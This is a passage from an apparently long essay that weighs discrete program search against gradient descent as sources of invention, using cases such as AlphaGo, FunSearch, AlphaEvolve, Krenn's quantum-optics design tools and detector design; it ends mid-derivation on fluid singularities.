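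Genetic programming's results depended heavily on computing power. Koza's group obtained no human-competitive results on its first machine, which it used from 1987 to 1994. It obtained 12 on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors that was 13,900 times as fast. The group also improved its methods over those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The two patentable inventions came from a run on that cluster that lasted 28.8 days, compared with an average of 3.4.

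Both were controllers, devices that keep a machine at a chosen setting, as cruise control does with a car's speed. The usual type, called PID, combines the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. *Automatic Synthesis Using Genetic Programming of an Improved General-Purpose Controller* (Keane, Koza and Streeter, 2002) reports that an evolved controller outperformed PID controllers tuned by the rules that Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published in 1995. The comparison used test systems that Åström and Hägglund had chosen.

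The search improved on the best human design available, but it started from that design. *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, a patent by Keane, Koza and Streeter, describes one improved PID controller and three controllers of other types. The PID controller keeps Åström and Hägglund's layout and changes only the tuning. For one of its settings, the evolved rule is their formula minus a correction of less than 0.1% for a standard test system. Each of the other three contains a complete Åström-Hägglund controller and adds evolved circuitry that further processes its output.

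### The ST5 antenna

The antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission owed less to an earlier design. Koza explains that a program can encode a wire antenna much as a draftsman would draw it, with an instruction that adds a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle. For example, a program might draw one centimetre of wire, turn 40 degrees and draw another half centimetre. A simulator then calculates how the bent wire would send and receive radio waves.

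For ST5, NASA's team scored each wire antenna on how well it matched the spacecraft's radio electrically at its transmitting and receiving frequencies, and on signal strength across the required range of directions, with a penalty for weak spots. At first each antenna had four identical arms, so the search had to design only one. After a change of orbit altered the required directions, the team switched to a single arm and had a new prototype in about a month. That version flew in 2006.

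The human design, supplied by a contractor, was a helix of four wires. Each spacecraft needed two antennas. On a full-size model, two of the contractor's antennas had an efficiency of 38%, and two evolved ones had 93%. The evolved design also took about three person-months instead of five and needed no extra circuitry to match it to the radio. These figures are for the four-armed version, and the comparison is with only one human design, so another engineer might have done as well.

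NASA's evolved antenna is the best early case for the claim that search can invent, because no neural network took part. It is weaker support for the claim that the search must be through programs. NASA's team also ran a second evolutionary algorithm, which represented each antenna as a list of numbers giving the positions of its bends. Its antennas performed very similarly to those from the first algorithm, which evolved discrete programs.

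### How AlphaGo searched

AlphaGo's search began with trained networks, whereas the genetic programming runs began with random candidates. DeepMind's 2016 paper describes a policy network that learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players with 57% accuracy. A value network, trained on games that AlphaGo's own networks had played against each other, estimated who would win from a given position.

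A Go position typically allows hundreds of moves, so searching every continuation is impossible. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a small part of the tree by repeating four steps thousands of times.

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move.
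3. It evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, rough game played to the end.
4. It uses the result to update the average for every move on the path that led there.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. In the first step, it picks the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from this position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is a bonus for plausible-looking moves that the search has seldom tried.

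Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position with three moves, c is 1, and Q is the chance of winning.

| Move | P | Tries | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.099 | 0.649 |
| B | 0.15 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.850 |

The search tries C next, although the policy network gives it a low probability. If the new result is only 0.20, C's average drops to 0.40 and its score to about 0.57, so the search goes back to A. If C instead keeps doing well, the search tries it more and more often, and AlphaGo might play it.

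### Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played lower. Lee took more than ten minutes to answer and lost the game. Budd and Scarfe recount that he later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

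Cade Metz of *Wired* reported at the time that David Silver, who led the research, had looked up AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. It was about 1 in 10,000. The number is only a prediction about people, though it is often misread as a measure of how good or original the move was.

It does show that imitation would almost never have produced the move. The version of AlphaGo in the 2016 paper took P from its network trained to imitate human players, and if the version that played Lee did the same, the search had to overcome a strong bias against the move. With P at 0.0001 and the paper's value of 5 for c, an untried move has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 tries of other moves and 0.5 after a million. The search first tries such a move late, and tries it again only if the first evaluation is good.

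That evaluation came largely from the value network, which gradient descent had fitted to millions of self-play positions. Tree search selected the move for evaluation, and the fitted network helped identify it as strong. We can't tell from the 1-in-10,000 figure how much each contributed.

The fourth game showed the drawback of relying on the policy network. According to Metz, AlphaGo had also rated Lee's 78th move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had not prepared for it, played badly afterwards and lost.

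### Taking the search away

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, makes it easier to separate the contribution of the search from that of the network. It learned without human games, and a single network supplied both the move probabilities and the evaluation of positions. DeepMind rated it with and without tree search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

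| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo as it played Lee Sedol in 2016, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo as it beat the European champion in 2015, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Budd and Scarfe cite the same kind of gap in AlphaZero as proof that its search is vital. But after two years of progress, the network alone, using a single pass, was also nearly as strong as the complete 2015 system, which combined weaker networks with tree search.

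The network learned from the results of searches. In each training game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 passes of tree search per move. Gradient descent then adjusted the network so that the probability it gave each move came closer to the share of passes the search had spent on that move. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search spent 40% of its passes on it, the adjustment raised the probability towards 40%. The next search used the improved network and could look further, so the network then had better results to learn from. Budd and Scarfe describe this as amplifying intuition by reasoning and then distilling the conclusions back into intuition.

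Training used about nine trillion passes of search, over 29 million games of roughly 200 moves each. The rating of 3,055 measures a network that played without search but was trained with it, so it is little evidence of what a network could do if search were never used.

Search at play time also failed to correct some of the network's errors. Budd and Scarfe report that researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, and that it won 97% of its games while playing poor Go. KataGo's developers then trained it against such attacks, but the attack still worked 17.5% of the time. Tree search can only be as good as its evaluations, and KataGo's network incorrectly evaluated the positions that the opponent steered it into.

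### Chess without search at play time

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without searching ahead through lines of play. The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

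The network learned to predict move evaluations made by Stockfish, a conventional chess program built around a very fast search. Stockfish evaluated about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, taking a twentieth of a second for each, or about 24 years of processor time in total. Search therefore produced every evaluation the network learned from, although the network still had to generalise, because nearly all the positions in a new game are absent from the data.

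It also had weaknesses that search normally fixes. Its rating against other chess programs was only about 2,300, probably because they exploit tactical mistakes that people miss. When several moves all looked completely winning, it tended to switch between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

Later work has narrowed the gap between networks with and without search, but has not closed it. In December 2024, another DeepMind team trained language models on board games and found that adding tree search during play still made them stronger. In chess, they reached grandmaster level while considering about as many moves as a human grandmaster does. Stockfish, by contrast, added a network to an existing search. Since 2020 it has used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and it still searches millions of them per second. In both cases,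 combining a network with search gives the best results, and a better network needs less search to reach a given strength.

These networks used search during training instead of during play. That supports Chollet to the extent that their knowledge originally came from discrete search, but it is also evidence that a network can absorb what a search has found and apply it to new positions. The earlier evidence from chess and Sokoban showed that some networks also plan internally, so "without search" here means only without a search that people programmed.

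But tree search isn't always needed in training either. In DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the developers also improved the network that imitated people without any tree search. They had it play against versions of itself and used gradient steps to make the moves in won games more likely. Choosing its moves in a single pass, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego from self-play alone, with no tree search in training or in play, and won 84% of its games against expert human players online. Both networks learned by trying moves and finding out whether they won, as Sutton's account requires. They are harder to explain on Chollet's account, because neither learned from a tree search or a search through programs.

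## Language models inside evolutionary search

Genetic programming changes programs at random, so most of its changes make a program worse or break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that usually leave the program able to run and occasionally contain a good idea. Several research groups have therefore used language models in place of random mutation and crossover. Their systems repeat a four-step loop.

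1. The computer picks one or more programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt, often with their scores.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. If the program works, it goes into the archive. The computer favours high scores when it picks the next programs, but it also keeps varied ones, so that near-copies of one idea don't take over.

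Gradient descent produced the language model, and the loop around it is a discrete program search, so Chollet and his critics can each credit the resulting discoveries to the method they favor. Experiments that remove or replace one part of the loop help to measure how much that part contributes.

### FunSearch and cap sets

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, presented a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 00, 01 and 02 can't all belong to one, because their first digits add up to 0 and their second digits to 3. For two digits, the largest cap sets have four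 members, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there are 6,561 strings and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ collections of them, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 members.

The language model wrote only the function that assigns each string a priority. People wrote the rest of the program, a fixed skeleton that goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a forbidden trio, so the output is always a valid cap set. The slides *FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026), by one of the system's creators, describe the choice of skeleton as crucial.

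The search started from a function that gives every string the same priority. If ties go to the string that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton collects exactly the strings made of 0s and 1s, because any string containing a 2 completes a trio with two earlier ones. For n = 8, that is 2⁸ = 256 strings, about half the record. The evaluator scored each function by the size of its cap set, so partial progress from there raised the score.

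Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, the worse labelled version 0 and the better version 1, and the language model wrote version 2. The archive was divided into "islands" that evolved independently. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a top program from a surviving island. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a cap set with 512 members, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

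People contributed more to a related result about how fast the largest cap set grows as n increases. When its size is approximated as Cⁿ, the best earlier lower bound on C was 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised this to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program, noticed that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically, and restricted the search to collections with that symmetry. The bound then rose to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the improvement came after people had narrowed the search. They could find the symmetry because the result was a readable program. The final construction starts from a set of 237,984 strings, but the program that generates this set has only a few lines. This is good evidence for Ventura and Brown's advice to search for compact generators.

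FunSearch's programs also worked on larger problems than those used to evolve them. One task was to pack items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved its rule on problems of the smallest standard size out of four, where the rule needed 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum. At the largest size, the excess was 2.47%. A common rule called "best fit" needed 5.81% more bins than the minimum at the smallest size and 4.94% more at the largest.

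Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the language model used little knowledge of the problems and served mainly as a source of varied, valid programs. Their choice of model also made little difference to the results, as long as it had been trained on enough code. So in this system the fitted network mostly supplied variation, and the discoveries depended heavily on the evaluator, the archive and the people who wrote the skeleton.

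### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can rewrite files of hundreds of lines instead of single functions of 10 to 20 lines, and that it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it also benefits from more capable language models. Its best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers).

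Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. For example, the top-right entry is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which Strassen's method computes as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. This still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other entries. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

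Finding a better method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices can be turned into a curve-fitting problem. In a method with 48 multiplications, each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and the product contributes to each of the answer's 16 entries with a further weight. Each multiplication therefore has 48 weights, for a total of 2,304. Expanding the products gives 4,096 coefficients, and in a correct method 64 of them equal 1 and the rest equal 0. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in these coefficients, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The computer then rounds the weights, for example from 0.4998 to 0.5, and checks whether the rounded method is exactly right.

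Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program for finding ways to multiply matrices with few multiplications. The evaluator ran each rewritten version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Across 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve added random noise to the weights and gradients, a penalty for weights far from a whole or half number, and a limit on large weights that tightened and loosened in cycles. The evolved programs improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. For 4 × 4 matrices, one found a method with 48 multiplications, whose weights are complex numbers (numbers that can include a multiple of the square root of −1).

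The result belongs in two cells of the grid from the first section. The optimiser is a discrete program that came from search, so it goes in the upper left. The multiplication method is also discrete, but it came from gradient descent and rounding, so it goes in the upper right, with the blend of x\*x and x + x. AlphaEvolve never searched through multiplication methods directly. To count this discovery as a product of discrete search alone, Chollet would have to argue that the evolved optimiser was indispensable.

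AlphaEvolve was probably not the first method to multiply 4x4 matrices using 48 multiplications, although Novikov and colleagues described it that way. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, which adjusts continuous numbers to reduce squared errors. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is still distinct from his. According to Dumas and colleagues, later work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), found that the two algorithms belong to different families and that Kaporin's requires complex numbers.

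In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the number of multiplications AlphaEvolve's algorithm needs for matrices of ordinary numbers could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Dumas and colleagues answered this, one of his objections, by using the algorithm's symmetries to find a change of coordinates that turned all its weights into ordinary fractions.

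His doubts about the practical value have held up better. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the additions and other simple operations to 204, from 315 in the version by Dumas and colleagues. But that still makes 252 operations in total, while the ordinary method needs only 112, made up of 64 multiplications and 48 additions. The new method saves work only when each entry is itself a large block, because multiplying large blocks takes much more computation than adding them. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using it at every level of the recursion takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

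AlphaEvolve's most useful results may be the less famous ones. Google uses a rule it evolved to decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. One on which it would take 80% of the processor and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, because it would have a lot of memory left and little processor capacity to use it with. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read, predict and debug it. This is direct evidence for the value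 of discrete programs, at least where people have to rely on the result.

### The problems people chose

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%.

Davis objects that the AlphaEvolve paper describes only the 13 problems with improvements. It also doesn't report how much human time and computing the results took, or how many settings the researchers tried first. Without this information, readers can't tell how well the system would do on a new problem. Davis also questions how much some of the improvements matter. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868,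 so the new arrangement closed 0.36% of the gap between the previous record and the limit. Davis thinks the earlier record of 592 was probably more fruitful, since it came from a broader study of geometric symmetry that others could build on.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the study, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of more traditional optimisation tools and says the group has released its prompts and the system's outputs. A better formulation of the problem or a hint about a relevant theorem from a person sometimes determined whether the search set a new record or got stuck.

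### What evolution adds

In the simplest alternative to evolution, the language model answers the same prompt many times and the computer keeps the best program. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the archive. With the same amount of computing, this version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. Removing background information from the prompt also made the results worse. On matrix multiplication, performance also fell when they used only a small language model, let AlphaEvolve change only the loss function, or prevented it from improving its own prompts. They ran each version three times.

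Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's program-evolving system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling drew 2,000 separate programs from a language model and kept the best. Sequential sampling drew 20 programs at a time and included three programs from the previous batch, with their results, in each new prompt. It chose the three at random from those that had run successfully, so a high score gave a program no advantage until the final choice. All three methods used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family and had a budget of $20 per problem.

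Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table covers four of the problems and includes AlphaEvolve's published results for comparison. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square: sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
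| Placing 11 points in a triangle: smallest area any three enclose (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |

The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, an inequality from the study of waves, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three cheaper methods did the same. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. None of the systems could have made this change, because people fix the formulation before the search starts. Critics who want machines to invent their own problems object to the same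 limit.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Improving the matrix program took 15 mutations that had to work together. Suppose each useful change turns up once in 100 attempts. If the evaluator rewards each change as it is found, evolution can collect all 15 in about 1,500 attempts. A system that always restarts from the original program would have to make all 15 changes at once, which would happen once in 10³⁰ attempts. The real difference is much smaller because a good language model can make several useful changes at once, but evolution should still help most when a solution needs many steps. On several of the nine problems, a language model can probably write a good numerical optimiser in one attempt, so evolution would add little.

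The small budget is another possible explanation. On the kissing number problem, $20 was far too little for all three methods, so we can't tell from those results which would do best with more. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the experiments were expensive. But they cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for proofs of open theorems and found that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

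With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Showing the model earlier attempts therefore helped in the competitions, even without selecting those attempts by score.

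A poor evaluator can also make evolution look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design procedures in which a small language model answers competition mathematics questions in several steps. The search scored each procedure on 30 questions, each tried three times. With so few questions, a lucky procedure can beat a better one. On the next year's questions, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10%, and all of them did worse than asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers tested the leading candidates more thoroughly before choosing a winner, independent sampling found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

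### Counting samples

The ShinkaEvolve paper emphasises how few programs the system needs. It found its record circle packing in 150 generations of one new program each, for about $12. FunSearch needed about a million samples for its results, and AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

These numbers come from different problems, so they can't be compared directly. The prompt also accounts for part of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency. The default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to put circles at the corners and edges, and a recommended software package for the optimisation. In runs by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve found the record packing in three of three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that contained very little expert advice. The advice seems to help only ShinkaEvolve, since both simple methods did worse with it.

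Better language models probably account for much of the rest. If a more capable model needs fewer attempts, gradient training is doing some of the work that search used to do. Chollet's proposed design also divides the work between a trained network and search. The more of it the network does, the harder it is to credit an invention to search alone.

### Learning during the search

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve store their past attempts as whole programs. DreamCoder stored reusable parts instead, which made long programs much easier to find. Matthew Siper, Ahmed Khalifa and Julian Togelius tested a similar idea in 2026 on programs that generate game levels, and found that a growing library of reusable parts improved the evolved programs. The result supports Chollet's idea of a shared library of abstractions, although designing game levels is very different from solving an open mathematical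 problem.

Another possibility is to change the language model itself. AlphaEvolve relies on its language models' existing abilities rather than training them on the problem at hand, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. TTT-Discover, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), does train the model on that problem. The model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to make successful programs more likely. If training raises the rate of useful changes from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 50, the next 1,000 attempts will contain about 20 useful changes instead of about one.

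Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore designed the training to favour the most promising solutions, even at the expense of the average. Using a language model that anyone can download, they improved on AlphaEvolve's result for Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible.

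TTT-Discover fits Sutton's account well, because it tries programs, evaluates them and retains what worked, partly in the parameters of a neural network. Chollet can point out that it still searches through discrete programs, but gradient descent does part of the adapting, as it does in test-time training on ARC-AGI puzzles. To measure how much gradient descent contributes, researchers would have to give a version with fixed parameters the same evaluator, archive and computing budget, and compare the best programs each version finds.

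## Inventions found by gradient descent

One clear invention by gradient descent would refute Chollet's claim that only discrete search can invent. There are candidates in experimental physics, mathematics, machine learning and protein design. All of them involve some discrete steps, because computers restart from new random numbers, round results and discard those that fail a test, and people choose the space of possibilities beforehand. The examples are compatible with Chollet's claim only if these steps, rather than gradient descent, found the invention. Starting gradient descent from 1,000 random points, for example, is a form of trial and selection, which Sutton's account requires, but it doesn't search through combinations of symbols.

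### Melvin and Theseus

The physicist Mario Krenn has designed quantum optics experiments using both methods, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The experiments produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked in ways that classical physics can't explain.

Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, presented Melvin, a program that places components such as beam splitters, mirrors and holograms at random in the paths of the light. It calculates the resulting quantum state and keeps the layout if the state meets the user's criteria. In one task with about 10¹⁵ possible layouts, Melvin took roughly 150 hours on a laptop to find 51 that produced different kinds of entanglement, including the first workable design for a state in which three photons always agree on one of three values.

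Melvin could also save a successful layout as a new component, much as DreamCoder saves functions. With this ability, it took about 90 minutes on average to find a device that moves a photon through a cycle of three states, but without it, Melvin found none in 250 hours. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), Melvin has led to a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world, so discrete search has certainly produced inventions in this field.

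Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) presented Theseus in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*. Theseus replaced the random search with gradients. Inverse design means specifying the desired behaviour and working back to a device that produces it. Theseus starts with a graph that contains every allowed connection. Each point represents a photon path, and each edge represents a possible photon pair and has an adjustable weight.

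Suppose there are four paths, a, b, c and d, each with a detector. All four detectors register a photon if the source produces the pairs ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. The weight of this outcome is

w(ab)·w(cd) + w(ac)·w(bd) + w(ad)·w(bc)

and the square of its size gives the relative probability. If the three products are 1, −0.8 and 0, the total is 0.2. When the outcome is unwanted, gradient descent can move the second product towards −1 until the terms cancel. Melvin gets no such partial credit, because a layout either meets the criteria or doesn't.

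The loss combines the state's distance from the target with a small penalty on large weights. Once the match is good enough, the computer removes an edge and optimises the rest again. It repeats this until only a small graph is left, which a physicist can often understand.

| Task | Discrete search | Theseus |
|---|---|---|
| Find layouts for 81 kinds of three-photon entanglement | 51 in 150 hours | 51 in under 15 minutes, 76 in two hours |
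| Find a gate in which one photon controls another, with more than two states each | 150,000 processor-hours | 1 processor-second |

Theseus was 600 times as fast on the first task and about 500 million times as fast on the second. Gradients don't account for all of the speedup, because Theseus also used a more convenient description of the experiments.

Theseus also found a solution that a search through on-or-off connections would have missed. Mathematicians had proved that this kind of equipment can't perfectly produce a state in which six photons agree on one of three values, because an unwanted outcome always appears. In the solution from Theseus, each wanted outcome has weight w and the unwanted one has weight w³. With every connection at full strength (w = 1), the unwanted outcome is as likely as each wanted one, but with w = 0.1 it accounts for only about one detection in 30,000.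 Lowering w can bring the state as close to perfect as the experimenter likes, but it also lowers the detection rate.

*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review Krenn co-wrote shortly before Theseus, argues that discrete search has the advantage that people can often interpret its results. Theseus gained much of the same advantage by removing edges. Its successor, PyTheus, produced a design for entangling two photons that have never interacted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong, since it looked nothing like the one Anton Zeilinger's group had proposed in 1993. PyTheus's design was simpler, and a team in Nanjing built it in 2024 and confirmed that it worked.

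Removing edges is a discrete step, but it simplifies a solution that gradient descent has already found, so it doesn't support Chollet's claim. Later work gives him a better reply. Theseus solves one case at a time, and people worked out how its solutions extend to more photons. According to Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, a group led by Krenn's former student Sören Arlt has since developed a language model that generates blueprints for whole families of quantum states. The model writes them as code, so the general rule is a discrete program.

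### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn applied the same idea to much larger instruments. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves, which stretch space very slightly, by using lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. Ten optical elements can form more than 100 million detector layouts. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) represents most of the choice between layouts as numbers.

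Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* describes a search that starts with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that reflects no light has no effect, so smoothly lowering its reflectivity to zero removes it from the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters, including reflectivities, distances and laser power, and the right settings turn the grid into a known detector or a new one.

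Their program, Urania, works as follows.

1. It fills a pool with thousands of starting designs, many of them random.
2. It runs about 1,000 gradient descents in parallel. Each starts from a design in the pool, with better designs more likely to be picked, and a little random noise helps it escape poor solutions.
3. If a descent improves a design, the new version replaces the old one.
4. A separate process removes parts that have no effect on sensitivity and adds the simpler designs to the pool.

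A simulator scored each design at 100 frequencies and penalized excessive laser power. When the team used fewer frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were sensitive only at the frequencies tested. Gradient descent can therefore exploit a flawed evaluator, just as evolutionary search can.

The project took about 1.5 million processor-hours, partly because, as Krenn (2025) explains, such projects have had to estimate slopes by running the simulator several times. In the simplest version, the computer changes each parameter slightly in turn, which takes 188 runs for 187 parameters. Krenn and a co-author have since written a simulator that calculates the slopes directly.

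Urania found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade. The team had first tuned Voyager's settings by gradient descent for the same frequencies, so the improvement came from the new layouts. For signals from the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. The volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so this design would survey about 69 times the volume.

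These figures leave out thermal noise from the mirrors. This noise was unacceptably high in simplified versions with very short cavities, so the team had to optimise those versions again with longer cavities. The broadband design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full benefit at low frequencies. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the team needed months to understand one design. Its layout was new and included an extra three-kilometre ring, but it probably relied on theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in practice.

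Urania relies heavily on selection, so its designs are good evidence for Sutton, but they are weaker evidence for Chollet because the pool contains lists of adjustable numbers that gradient descent improves. Some choices are still discrete. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses three-by-three layouts with one of eight components in each cell. That gives 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations before counting the borders, and gradient descent tunes the settings of only one combination at a time. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning where the simulation has no usable gradient.

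Discrete search can also improve gradient descent itself. Feng and colleagues had language models evolve a modified version of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and a procedure for choosing its starting point. The result averaged a loss of 0.204 across eight new layouts, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser. The best general-purpose program-evolution system did worse than the standard optimiser, with a loss of 0.540. Program search helped most when it could draw on a library of earlier detector designs.

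### Singularities in fluid equations

Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the velocity gradient becomes infinite in finite time. A singularity is unstable if the slightest change to the starting flow prevents it from forming. Ordinary simulations rarely find unstable singularities because rounding errors alone change the flow enough to prevent them.

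Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched for them with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation instead of matching examples. The Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid, shows how this works. If u is the velocity, the equation is

uₜ + u·uₓ = 0

where the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it until the slope becomes infinite, at a time we can call t = 1. As that time approaches, the solution keeps its shape but shrinks:

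u(x, t) = (1 − t)^λ · U(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

U is the fixed shape, and λ controls how quickly it shrinks. Substituting this into the first equation removes time and leaves

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U)·U′ = 0

where U′ is the slope of U. This has smooth solutions of the right symmetry only when λ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

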